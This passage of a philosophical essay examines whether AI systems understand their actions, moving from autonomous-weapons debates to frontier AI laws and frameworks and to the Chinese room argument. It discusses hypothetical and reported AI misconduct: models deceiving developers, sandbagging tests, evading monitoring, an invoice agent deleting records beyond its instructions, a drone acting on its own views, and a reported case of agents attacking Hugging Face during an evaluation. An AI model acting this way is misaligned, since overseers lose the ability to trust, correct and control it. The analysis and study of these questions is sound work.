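3. So a human must make the decision.

The law of war requires attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians, and to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the expected military advantage. Heyns points out that lawyers explain the second rule, proportionality, with notions such as common sense, good faith and the "reasonable military commander". The ICRC adds that people surrender, or react to being wounded, in too many different ways to standardise in a target profile. It also notes that someone who is a lawful target when a weapon is launched can become a protected person before it strikes.

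The second step combines claims about two senses of understanding. Heyns doubts that robots can read a situation well enough to tell a wounded man from one lying in ambush, which is mainly about predictive understanding. He also doubts that they can weigh values, which is about normative understanding. Better performance would weaken both doubts. He treats both as matters of degree, and thinks a robot might satisfy the law if it only returned fire on a traditional battlefield, but not if it had to tell a civilian holding a large piece of metal from a fighter in plain clothes.

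Both Heyns and the Red Cross also claim that a machine is not a moral agent, however well it performs. Heyns bases this partly on the technology of his time, writing in 2013 that sentient robots and strong artificial intelligence were "not currently in the picture". The Red Cross does not allow that technical progress could change that, but it offers little argument on this point beyond classing software with inanimate objects.

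Even if the second step is right, the third follows only if somebody ought to judge each killing individually. Artillery crews fire at map coordinates and kill people they never see, and the commander who launched the drone did decide to use force. The Red Cross answers that she did not choose, or even know, the specific target, time or place. That is a real difference, though compared with artillery it seems to be one of degree. Heyns gives a moral reason for insisting on this difference. He thinks that some human being has to take responsibility for each life lost, and that if it is wrong in principle for a machine to decide whom to kill, technical skill could not make it right.

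The Red Cross recommended two bans, and only the second involves the premise that AI systems do not understand their actions. The first covers weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, so it concerns the users' understanding. The second covers weapons that target people, and the Red Cross bases it on the absence of moral agency as well as the legal difficulties above. But a gun that shoots down incoming missiles has no more understanding than one that shoots at soldiers, and the Red Cross would regulate it without banning it. On this view, lack of understanding is an objection mainly when the target is a person.

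### Acting for the right reasons

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, defend the second step with two arguments. The first is that nobody can reduce moral judgment to a list of rules, so a machine that works from rules cannot reproduce it. Programmers do not write out a language model's responses as rules, so anyone who now applies the argument to such a model has to say what else it lacks. Purves and his colleagues suggest some candidates, including moral imagination and moral experiences that feel a certain way, the last of which would require conscious understanding.

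Their second argument grants that a machine might make the same choices as an excellent soldier. They argue that it still would not make them for the right reasons, so its choices would be morally deficient in at least one respect. They imagine a racist who longs to kill members of some ethnic group and gets his chance when his country fights a just war against them. He attacks only lawful targets, yet most people would think there was something wrong with sending him. A machine feels no hatred, so they also imagine a sociopath who is unmoved by the harm he does.

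One objection is that real soldiers often lack the right reasons too. Conscripts may fight to avoid prison, and volunteers for pay or out of loyalty to friends. Armies send them anyway, and the law of war mostly regulates their conduct rather than their motives. Purves and his colleagues can accept much of this, because they claim to have found one defect, which other considerations could outweigh. A machine that spared many more civilians might still be the better choice.

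They could also reply that a soldier's usual motive matters less than what he can respond to. A conscript who is in the wood only because he fears prison may still see that the man on the ground is wounded, and hold his fire for that reason. If so, the argument is about whether machines can act for reasons. A machine could in principle do so if that requires only a dependable response to the morally relevant facts. But if it requires caring about the man, in a sense that involves feeling, the argument depends on consciousness.

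In *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, Michael Robillard (2018) argues that the whole approach is confused because it treats the weapon as making genuine decisions while denying that it could be responsible for them. He attributes the apparent decisions to the people who designed and deployed the weapon. People don't object to bullets because they lack the right reasons, and if a drone is only a complicated bullet, its lack of reasons shouldn't matter either. Robillard's objection is strong for simple weapons but weaker for a system that works out what to do in circumstances its designers never considered, because it is then less clear whose decision it was.

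### Arkin's case for machines

The roboticist Ronald Arkin denies that a weapon needs human judgment to behave well. In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), he proposed an "ethical governor", a software component that checks each attack before the robot makes it and blocks any that would violate constraints taken from the law of war and the rules of engagement. The robot does not need to understand why it must spare the wounded. Arkin could therefore accept that robots do not understand their actions and still reject the conclusion Heyns draws from this.

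He compares the robot with actual soldiers, not ideal ones. In later work he cites a US Army survey in Iraq in which about a tenth of the soldiers and marines said they had mistreated non-combatants. Heyns acknowledges that robots would typically not act from revenge, panic or prejudice. A soldier who cannot tell whether a stranger is a fighter may shoot at once to save himself, whereas a robot can move closer and fire only if someone shoots at it. Heyns also reports the argument that if robots could comply with the law better than people, armies might have a duty to use them.

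The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) objects that Arkin's side makes the wrong comparison. Humans use both autonomous and non-autonomous weapons, so the ICRC would compare people who choose specific targets with people who use weapons without choosing specific targets. The second group knows less about what it will hit, and the ICRC concludes that autonomy makes it even harder to comply with the law.

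That argument is persuasive for a weapon that matches shapes to a profile, but less so for one that understands what it sees. An ordinary missile aimed at an army truck cannot notice that children have climbed into the back. A weapon that noticed them and turned away would be acting on information that the person who launched it did not have. The Red Cross considers only what the user knows, because it holds that the law binds the user and not the weapon. But who must comply with the law is a separate question from which weapon would kill fewer civilians.

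Arkin's governor must detect that the man is wounded before it can apply the rule that protects him, so the predictive problem comes back. Arkin could answer that the army should use such robots only in narrow settings where the relevant facts are easy to detect. Heyns comes close to agreeing, since he accepts that robots might comply in some circumstances, especially alongside human soldiers.

### Meaningful human control

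Many campaigners and some states ask for "meaningful human control" over weapons. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, define the phrase with two conditions. Under the tracking condition, the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings. Under the tracing condition, what the system does must be traceable to at least one person involved in designing or operating it. That person must understand what the system can do and that others may legitimately hold them responsible for what it does.

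Neither condition requires a human to pull the trigger. An operator who has a few seconds to approve each target on a screen may have very little control in this sense. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* describes targeting that once took hours and now takes minutes or even seconds. By contrast, a ship's gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles on an empty sea could satisfy the tracking condition without understanding anything, because whatever flies fast towards the ship there is almost certainly something the captain has reason to destroy.

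In the wood, the surroundings help less, and the drone has to change its behaviour if the man turns out to be wounded or to be surrendering in a way nobody foresaw. A system that recognised moral reasons and acted on them looks like a promising way to meet the tracking condition there, and perhaps the only one. Recognition alone would not be enough, since some models judge an action wrong and then take it.

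The condition also refers to human reasons. A drone that formed its own view about which side deserved to win, and acted on it, would be responding to something like moral reasons, but its commanders would have lost control of it. A drone that refused an unlawful order is a harder case, because it would defy the person who sent it while perhaps respecting the reasons of the people who designed it to obey the law. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's definition counts both groups, so one would have to decide whose reasons are relevant.

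Moral understanding in the drone would not help with tracing, because some human would still have to understand the drone.

### What governments have agreed to

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, which the US Department of Defense issued in 2012 and reissued in 2023. Both versions require engineers to design autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when using force. Heyns welcomed the first version as a form of moratorium, because it barred some weapons unless they went through special approval. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, the United States explained that the appropriate level depends on context, and that human judgment does not require anyone to control the weapon manually. The directive's stated purpose is to reduce failures that could lead to unintended attacks. That reason would apply even to a system that understood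 its task but sometimes made mistakes.

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. In September 2026, after three years' work, its expert group agreed on a list of elements for a future instrument. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* describes the document as non-binding and reports that the United States sought flexibility in its wording on human judgment. In a session recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, said the elements require control and human judgment in order to ensure compliance with the law that applies in armed conflict.

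The American and UN wordings therefore both refer to human judgment, and neither gives an incapacity of machines as the reason for it. The directive applies the duty to how engineers design a weapon, whereas Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final UN text removed references to design and development. The UN text also dropped the reference to ethical considerations, where an argument like Heyns's would have fit.

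The definition of an autonomous weapon does not address whether the system understands what it does. According to a United Nations transcript, In den Bosch told delegates that the definition depends on what a system can do, not on what it was designed to do. At the same session, Türkiye stated for the record its view that the references to control and human judgment create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control.

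An earlier draft came closer to a claim about machines. *Box V* (2026), Stop Killer Robots' March statement to the expert group, welcomed that the draft still recognised that responsibility and accountability "cannot be transferred to machines". But people can hold that view without thinking that machines lack understanding. Similarly, the law does not punish young children as adults, though they understand a fair amount.

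The treaty's review conference ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that states gave the expert group two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Nearly 100 countries wanted binding rules. According to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026), the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, and any one state can block a decision because the treaty's members act by consensus.

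The premise did come up before the conference. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) notes that the UN human rights office questioned whether machines can make the complex assessments that the law requires. In September, Russia had taken a position closer to Arkin's, telling the United Nations meeting that these weapons already offer advantages under humanitarian law. But it also called human control an important element of compliance, and wanted each state to choose the form of that control. The states disagreed more about binding rules than about what machines understand.

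### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The same question arose in a contract in early 2026, when the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose and Anthropic insisted on two exceptions: mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In a February statement, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defence, but that today's frontier models were not reliable enough to power them. He added that, without proper oversight, nobody could rely on such weapons to show the critical judgment of trained troops. He also offered to work with the Pentagon to make them more reliable.

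The Pentagon replied that it did not want to use AI for weapons that operate without human involvement, and that a supplier should not dictate its operational decisions. It then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

Amodei's reasons include a version of the premise, since he said the models had worse judgment than soldiers. But he was describing current models, and an offer to improve them would make little sense if he thought the defect was permanent. The Red Cross, by contrast, thinks no improvement would help. The Pentagon's argument was about who has the authority to set limits, and it did not depend on how much Claude understood.

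### If the drone understood

*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) reports that the philosopher Linda Eggert, in discussing meaningful human control, separates problems of compliance, dignity and responsibility. If the drone in the wood recognised that the man was wounded and that it would be wrong to attack him, this normative understanding would make the most difference to compliance. If the drone could also read situations accurately and act on what it recognised, Heyns's doubts about distinction and proportionality would be much weaker, as would the argument that moral judgment cannot be written as rules.

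The argument from restraint would also weaken. The ICRC values the human capacity to hold back even when force would be lawful, and Heyns fears weapons that meet the legal minimum but can never do more. A drone that spared a lawful target because he was young and plainly terrified would address both points. But it is far from certain that an army would buy a weapon that might do this.

The objection from dignity is harder to answer. If treating an enemy with dignity means giving proper weight to his life before killing him, a drone that understood norms and acted on reasons could do it. But when Heyns asks for someone to internalise the cost of each death, he seems to want a person who will feel it and have to live with it. That requires consciousness, which a drone could lack however well it chose its targets.

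Heyns also writes that machines "lack morality and mortality". Normative understanding might answer the complaint about morality, but not the one about mortality. If mortality matters because only a being that can die grasps what it is taking away, this is again a point about experience. If it matters because fighters should share the risk, the objection also applies to a human who flies a drone from another continent. Heyns says that drones raise the same problem in a milder form.

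The problem of responsibility would also remain if a drone understood its actions. A court cannot imprison a drone, and the drone's understanding would not determine which human should answer for a wrongful death. Whether this leaves a gap in responsibility is a general question about fault, which also arises outside weapons.

Understanding might strengthen the objection that these weapons are unpredictable. If a weapon fires at anything shaped like a tank, a commander can predict fairly well what it will do. A weapon that weighs each person's circumstances is harder to predict, especially if nobody can inspect how it does so. The more a weapon's judgment resembled a soldier's, the more easily the weapon might fall under the Red Cross's other ban, on weapons whose effects their users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain.

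## Frontier AI rules that treat the model as able to know and conceal

Critics of autonomous weapons mostly fear a machine that does not understand what it is looking at. Legislators who regulate frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, fear nearly the opposite, and their rules provide for a model that notices when people are checking on it, plans ahead, and hides what it is doing. Such rules would have little point if AI systems could never have predictive understanding.

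The rules do not state that any existing model can know things and conceal them. California's legislators wrote only of a "concern" that advanced systems "could have" capabilities that pose catastrophic risks. Someone who thinks that today's models understand nothing can therefore support these rules as a precaution, though their purpose is harder to explain if no machine could ever understand anything.

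### California's comparison with a human

California's law on frontier models, SB 53, dates from 29 September 2025. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), it applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and requires them to report serious incidents to the state. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk.

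A risk is catastrophic if it is foreseeable that the company's model will contribute materially to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft "if the conduct had been committed by a human".

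That last phrase lets legislators use the categories of criminal law without deciding whether a model has a mind. Theft generally requires an intention to deprive the owner, and murder also requires a guilty state of mind. If the legislators had written of a model "committing theft", a developer could have replied that no model can steal because software intends nothing. The comparison blocks this reply because the test is whether a person who did what the model did would be guilty.

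But the imagined person must have some state of mind, and the legislators did not specify which. Suppose an AI agent at a payments company moves $2 billion of customers' money into an account that nobody approved. A clerk who made the same transfers because she misread a table would be careless, while one who made them to pay for a project of her own would be a thief. One way to choose between the clerks is to ask what people who act like this usually intend, given, say, false entries that covered the gap. Another is to imagine a clerk with whatever information and goals seem to have driven the agent. Both still require evidence about what the agent was keeping track of, so the comparison with a person only spares everyone from deciding whether that evidence shows that the agent has a mind.

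SB 53 also refers to oversight in an unusual way. It makes the absence of human oversight part of what counts as a catastrophic risk, whereas Article 14 of the AI Act uses oversight to reduce risk. One plausible reason is that prosecutors can already charge a person who directs a model to steal, and the clause covers cases where there is no such person.

The legislators' choice of the word "evading" is weak evidence that they thought a model could escape control on purpose. The word does imply purpose, since nobody would say that a car evades its driver's control when its brakes fail and it rolls downhill. The legislators also had a more neutral phrase, "loss of control", which they use when they separately require companies to report a loss of control that causes death or injury. But their findings attribute catastrophic risks to "malicious uses and malfunctions" and give loss of control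 as an example, which suggests that they thought of a runaway model as a faulty product.

The clause on deception is harder to read that way. A company has 15 days to report a model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert" the company's controls or monitoring, if this demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. This duty applies even if nobody has been harmed. The clause does not apply to an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, so a company can test for deception without reporting each positive result.

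The legislators did not define "deceptive techniques". Future of Privacy Forum's summary of the law, *California's SB 53*, describes the clause as covering a model "deliberately evading developer safeguards". The word "deliberately" isn't in the clause, but it is a natural addition because "to subvert" already expresses a purpose. On its ordinary meaning, the clause assumes a model with predictive understanding, one that can represent what its developer is able to observe and predict what would mislead them. The model need not recognise that deceiving its developer is wrong or feel anything while doing so.

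### New York's borrowed wording

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed the original in December 2025 and an amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment, New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repealed the earlier article and replaced it with one that closely follows California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the two states use the same definition of catastrophic risk. They also use the same clause on deceptive techniques.

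Two large states, California and New York, now have laws that provide for deceptive models. New York's law adds little evidence about what legislators believe, because its lawmakers wanted to match California and would probably have adopted the same wording whatever they thought about machine minds.

The most relevant difference is the deadline. In New York, a company has 72 hours to report an incident, starting when it determines that one has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. Three days is too short to settle whether a model deceived anyone in a philosophically demanding sense, so in practice engineers will compare what the model did with what it reported. That favours reading "deceptive techniques" as a pattern that people can find in a log.

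Both states impose the duties on the developer. A New York company that fails to report can face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, but the law does not penalize the model. A legislature can therefore treat a model as capable of deceit without holding it legally responsible.

### The European list of tendencies

The European Union's counterpart is a voluntary code that companies can sign to show they meet the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk. Its safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security*, dates from 10 July 2025. The code refers repeatedly to what a system understands, which Article 14 of the Act does not mention.

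Signatories must always assess four risks, including loss of control. The drafters define this as people losing "the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". They trace it to causes such as deception, power-seeking, a model's resistance to having its goals modified, and "self-reasoning". Self-reasoning covers a model's ability to reason about itself and its surroundings, including "its ability to know if it is being evaluated".

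CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that signatories must consider a model's propensities, or what it tends to do, as well as its capabilities. A model may be able to lie, for example, without tending to do so. The drafters list long-term planning, deceiving people, recognising a test and evading human oversight among the capabilities, all of which involve at least some predictive understanding. Propensities are closer to the question of reason-guided action because they concern what a model does with such abilities.

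One of the propensities is "lawlessness", which means acting "without reasonable regard" to legal duties that a person in a similar situation would have, or to the legally protected interests of those affected. Like California's legislators, the drafters compare the model with an imagined person. But they do not distinguish a model that fails to recognise a duty from one that recognises it and disregards it. The term does not assume that models have any normative understanding, because a model with none could still be lawless.

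The list has quotation marks around "hallucinate", "goal-pursuing", "power-seeking" and "colluding", but not around "deceive" or "know". People put quotation marks around a word when they don't want it taken literally, so the drafters might have thought that models could literally deceive and know things but not literally collude. However, "power-seeking" appears without quotation marks on the next page, so the difference may only show that several people wrote the document.

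Other provisions depend on these capacities in practice. Signatories must test models in ways that minimise the risk of a model deceiving the testers, for example by "sandbagging", or performing below its true ability. They must also protect a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, against insiders. The drafters' examples include disgruntled employees, spies, and the model itself.

### What the companies' frameworks assume

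Developers' frameworks are more specific about which capacity matters. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (17 April 2026) sets capability levels at which the company must assess a model more closely, including one for "stealth and situational awareness". A model reaches this level when it reasons about means and ends so well that, without further safeguards, the company "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". Stealth is the ability to get around basic oversight, and situational awareness is the "ability to discover and use relevant details of its deployment setting".

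That is close to a definition of predictive understanding. The invoice agent would show such understanding if it lowered its estimate of the loss after learning that a recent copy existed. The definition does not require the agent to care about the customers or to know that its instructions protect them.

Google DeepMind considers a model's tendencies separately. It can accept the risk from a model at this level if the model is very unlikely to have tendencies that would make it dangerous. A model could therefore understand its situation very well and still pass, which implies that the company does not regard understanding itself as the problem.

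Google DeepMind now takes its misalignment levels more seriously. In version 3.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, from September 2025, these levels were exploratory and "intended for illustration only", and the company did not base any decision about whether a risk was acceptable on them. The new level, introduced seven months later, came with its own procedure for deciding whether to deploy a model.

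OpenAI's wording is more openly psychological. *Our updated Preparedness Framework*, which announced version 2 of the framework in April 2025, included undermining safeguards, long-range autonomy, and sandbagging among its categories for further research, and explained sandbagging as "intentionally underperforming". To do this, a model must recognise that it is in a test and have an ability that it does not show. Researchers now measure how often models recognise tests. In August 2026, a month after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

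OpenAI also has a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for its legal duties in California and Europe. The framework's four risk tiers match the four risks in the European code and include loss of control.

SB 53 requires every large developer's framework to describe how the company handles risks from using its models internally, including the risk of "a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms". Anthropic, which has published its own compliance framework for the law, must therefore also address this possibility. A company could not sensibly describe how it handles that risk while assuming that its models are incapable of circumventing oversight.

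These documents draw on one another, so they are not independent judgments that models can know and conceal things. California's legislators noted that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, and made a version of that practice compulsory. The companies then wrote new documents in the regulators' terms, and Google DeepMind cites Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks as background to its own. The agreement among the documents is evidence of what a fairly small group of people thinks is worth guarding against, though that group includes those with the best access to the models.

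### Why developers explain themselves to a model

Safety frameworks are for employees and regulators, but developers also write documents that tell the model how to behave. The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec, published on 29 October 2026, is organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, reducing harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), OpenAI reorganised the document to explain why the model should act as it does.

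Rules need explanations because they cannot cover every case. The invoice agent's instructions forbid it to touch the customer database, but taken literally, they let it delete the backup if the error is there instead. Suppose the company had added that customers depend on these records and nobody could recreate them. An agent that understood this would see that the backup matters just as much, and that an empty rehearsal copy does not matter at all. To see this, it would need predictive understanding of what a deletion would destroy and normative understanding of why the rule exists. For the explanation to be effective, the agent would also have to leave the backup alone because of the explanation, which is reason-guided action.

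CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that under OpenAI's guidelines, models must understand what users, developers and OpenAI intend and value, "rather than simply following instructions literally". Infobae describes an example in which a user asks for help comparing job offers. The model may take into account that she once said she wanted predictable hours, as long as it shows her that assumption and lets her correct it. OpenAI hopes such guidance will help models apply human values in unfamiliar situations.

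But the Model Spec gives its reasons a limited role. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that benefiting humanity is OpenAI's goal, not one that models should pursue autonomously. Models should follow a chain of command from OpenAI through developers to users, even where some people would disagree with the result. The reasons in the preamble help when it is unclear how the Spec applies, much as a judge uses a statute's purpose to work out what it requires but not to strike it down.

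OpenAI argues for this limit by saying that if it trained models to obey only the instructions that were good for society, it would be deciding moral questions for everyone. This worry about a company's power does not depend on the premise that models lack understanding, and it would be at least as strong if they understood morality perfectly. The new version also includes guidance on supporting human oversight and correction. So OpenAI wants its models to understand what people intend, but it still wants people to be able to overrule the models.

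Anthropic's constitution for Claude relies on reasons even more. In the long version, published in January 2026, Anthropic explains why it wants Claude to behave in particular ways. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, a commentary on the October changes, Zvi Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's "principles and rules of action" with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue, and thinks the contrast may have widened. Acting from character requires more of a model than following a rule. A kind person helps someone who has fallen over because she sees that they are hurt, without looking up whether she should. If Anthropic's approach works as intended, Claude's behaviour is reason-guided, whereas a model could satisfy much of a rulebook just by matching its actions to a list, without being guided by the reasons behind the rules. Neither approach requires conscious understanding, and Anthropic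 treats the question of whether Claude has experiences as open.

There are more modest explanations for why these documents give reasons. Some of the reasons may be for human readers, since, as CNA notes, a written constitution also makes the values that shape a system more transparent. Training on text that explains a rule might also improve a model's behaviour in new cases without the model grasping the explanation, much as a student can pick up good habits from worked examples without learning the theory. The developers are betting that explanations change a model's behaviour in roughly the way they would change a thoughtful person's, and they could be right about that even if what goes on inside the model remains unsettled.

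The documents also do not show that the attempt has succeeded. OpenAI acknowledges that its current models do not fully reflect the Spec, and says it is exploring training methods that would make them internalise it. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers, so they teach little about difficult cases. They would also be poor tests of understanding, because when honesty, caution and the user's wishes all favour the same answer, a model could give it by following any one of them, or none.

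Mowshowitz also objects that the new Spec combines misaligned goals and execution errors as failures that originate with the model. He would keep them as separate sources of risk, as the earlier Spec did. If the invoice agent deletes the customer records because it confused two similar names, it has made an execution error. If it deletes them in pursuit of something nobody asked for, it may have known what it was doing. The company loses the same records either way, but better labels would prevent only the deletion caused by confusion.

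### Whether these texts only describe behaviour

A sceptic can reply that none of these drafters meant to say anything about understanding. Biologists say that viruses evade the immune system, and nobody concludes from this that viruses plan. Legislators have to describe dangerous behaviour, and the only vocabulary they have was made for people.

This reply works for much of the wording. California's legislators wrote about "conduct", and a virus could evade control in their sense. Google DeepMind defined its terms as abilities, which engineers can measure without a theory of mind. A regulator can also identify lawlessness by comparing what a model did with what the law would require of a person.

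The reply applies even when a model recognises a test. Until 2015, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised the conditions of an emissions test and cut pollution while the test lasted. The cars had nothing worth calling an understanding of what a test was, and people blamed those who had arranged for the software. A model said to know it is being evaluated might be doing something just as simple, such as reacting to a phrase that often appears in tests.

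Deception is more difficult. The European code first defines it as behaviour that will "systematically produce false beliefs in others". This describes only an effect, so it fits a moth that looks like bark, or a model that confidently repeats an error from its training data. But the code lists the tendency to hallucinate separately, so deception is presumably meant to be narrower. The rest of the definition goes beyond effects. It mentions behaviour "to achieve goals that involve evading oversight", and gives the example of a model that detects an evaluation and underperforms.

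Removing "intentionally" from OpenAI's description of sandbagging creates the same problem. If sandbagging just means scoring lower in tests than performance elsewhere would predict, it includes a model that finds the test's format confusing. Excluding that model requires adding that the low score serves one of the model's goals and that the model is responding to being measured. The description is then no longer behavioural, because it refers to what the model is aiming at and what information it is using.

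The Volkswagen example also does not fit the American laws. People at the company used the cars' software to deceive regulators, whereas SB 53 and the RAISE Act describe a model that uses deceptive techniques against its own developer. Unless an outsider has tampered with the model, no human is the deceiver.

The sceptic can reasonably reply that something can mislead without intending to. Birds ate the moths they could see, and the ones that looked like bark survived. Training might similarly reward behaviour that gets past a developer's checks, until the model misleads people without having any internal representation of them.

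Whether that answer succeeds depends on how flexible the behaviour is. A moth that looks like bark still looks like bark on a white wall. If a model's misleading behaviour is similarly fixed, it should stop working when the developer changes the monitoring, and "deception" is then a figure of speech. If the model adapts to the new monitoring, it must be tracking what the developer can see. It then meets the definition of predictive understanding, because it adjusts when the facts change. The sceptic may still deny that this is *real* understanding, but the rules require only the predictive kind.

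Even flexible deception would not show that a model knows it is doing wrong. When a person hides what she has done, a court can often infer that she knew it was forbidden, because that is usually why people hide things. The inference is weaker for a model, which might conceal a deletion only because people have tended to interrupt its work when they found out about one. It would then be treating the overseer as an obstacle, like an expired login, and could have learned to get past both without recognising that it wasn't allowed to get past either.

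## Arguments over whether a machine can understand at all

A sceptic can accept that a model adapts its deception to whatever its developer monitors and still deny that it really understands anything. Some philosophers defend that denial with arguments that don't depend on how well the machine performs. Others think that a machine that performs well enough does understand. Both sides often write "understanding" without saying which kind they mean, so people can end up supporting a rule about machine errors with an argument about whether machines have conscious experience.

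### The Chinese room

John Searle published the best-known argument against machine understanding in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). He imagines himself locked in a room with an English rule book that tells him which Chinese characters to pass out in response to those slipped under the door. He can't read Chinese, but the rules are so good that people outside take him for a native speaker.

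1. Searle follows the rules perfectly and doesn't understand a word of Chinese.
2. A computer running the same program does only what he does, which is to match symbols by their shape and put out other symbols.
3. So running the program does not make the computer understand Chinese.
4. Nothing here depends on what the rules are, so no program is enough for understanding.

Searle accepts that some machines can think, and writes that people "are precisely such machines". But he believes that brains produce understanding through their particular biology, which a program leaves out.

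According to the systems reply, Searle is only one component of the room, like a computer's processor. The understanding belongs to the whole system of Searle, rule book and notes, just as a person understands English although no single neuron does. Searle answers that if he memorised the rule book and did all the work in his head, the whole system would be inside him and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

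That answer is weaker than it looks, because Searle's sincere report that he understood nothing covers only the part of him that speaks English. Suppose someone asks him, in Chinese, whether it is safe to delete a customer database, and he writes characters that mean "only if there is a copy". Told in Chinese that there is a copy, he writes characters that mean "go ahead". Searle has no idea that the conversation was about databases, but something in his head kept track of the copy.

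Defenders of the robot reply think the room lacks contact with the world. They argue that a computer controlling a robot with cameras and arms could connect its symbols with the things it saw and handled. Searle responds that the camera's signals would reach him as more meaningless symbols, and that he would move the arms without knowing it. He adds that anyone who makes this reply has conceded that manipulating symbols is not enough. That is a fair objection to the claim that the program alone understands, but a weaker one to the claim that an AI agent understands, because an agent also acts on files and receives the results.

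Both of Searle's answers rely on what he would notice from inside, which suggests that his argument is mainly about conscious understanding. In later work he explicitly applied it to consciousness, where it is hard to dismiss because it is not obvious why following rules should produce any experience.

Searle's Chinese room argument is much less effective against predictive understanding. He stipulates that the room answers as well as a native speaker, including when the facts change, so something in the room must vary with those facts. Searle would object to the word "representing" in the definition, since he thinks the symbols mean something only to the people outside. But a company doesn't need to settle that dispute to find out whether its agent will work out that a deletion is permanent.

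Searle also points out, correctly, that a computer model of a rainstorm leaves nobody wet. But a simulated calculation is a real calculation, and software that models tomorrow's weather does forecast it. A system that simulates prediction therefore seems to make real predictions, though simulating experience may not produce real experience.

The picture of a man with a book may also mislead people about scale. A language model with 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) typically performs about 200 billion arithmetic operations for each fragment of a word. At one operation per second, Searle would need more than 6,000 years per fragment. The scale doesn't refute his argument, since fast arithmetic is no more obviously a mind than slow arithmetic, but it is a reason to be careful with intuitions about a process that nobody can picture.

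### A machine that looks up its answers

Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a simpler case, a machine whose programmers have written down every sensible conversation that could take place in an hour. The machine finds one that begins the way the current conversation has gone so far and types the next line from it. It could fool any judge for the hour, but Block thinks it has about as much intelligence as a toaster, because the programmers did all the thinking.

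Unlike the Chinese room, Block's machine also poses a problem for claims about predictive understanding. If it answers "only if there is a copy" because a programmer once wrote that line, it isn't keeping track of any copy. Good answers alone therefore don't establish understanding in any of the four senses, and how the system produces them matters.

The usual reply is that nobody could build the machine. If a judge had only ten sensible things to type at each of 100 turns, the list would need 10¹⁰⁰ branches, and the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. A real system that handles so many different questions must work out its answers from something far smaller than a complete list. Flexible behaviour is therefore good evidence that a system is doing more than looking things up. Block can accept this, because his claim was about what intelligence is, not how to detect it.

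A real model could still resemble Block's machine on particular questions. For example, it might answer a question about deletions by repeating a stock warning from its training text. To rule this out, testers need questions whose answers the model could not have stored, or some way of examining what happens inside it. Researchers have tried both with language models.

### Learning from text alone

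Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argue in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) that a system trained only on the form of language, such as strings of letters, cannot learn what the language means. They define meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker uses it to communicate, which usually concerns something outside language, but text contains only the expressions.

They illustrate this with two people stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it learns which messages tend to follow which. One day it cuts the cable and answers one of the islanders itself. It manages small talk, and when she describes a catapult she has made from coconuts, it can get by with the sort of praise people usually send. But when she writes that a bear is chasing her and asks how to defend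 herself with some sticks, the octopus cannot work out what she should do, because it doesn't know what a bear or a stick is.

This argument directly concerns predictive understanding. An agent that has learned only how people write about databases might produce the right words about a deletion without connecting them to what the command will do.

Bender also co-wrote the 2021 paper that called language models "stochastic parrots" that string together likely words without regard to meaning. In *Can AI systems have free will?* (2024), the philosopher Christian List answers this objection with a point from Levinstein and Herrmann. A system trained to predict text may do better if some of its internal states track the world, because people wrote the text about the world. For example, a map would help someone predict how a set of directions from Prague to Toronto continues. Training might therefore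 produce something like beliefs as a by-product. List agrees with Levinstein and Herrmann that whether it has done so is largely an empirical question.

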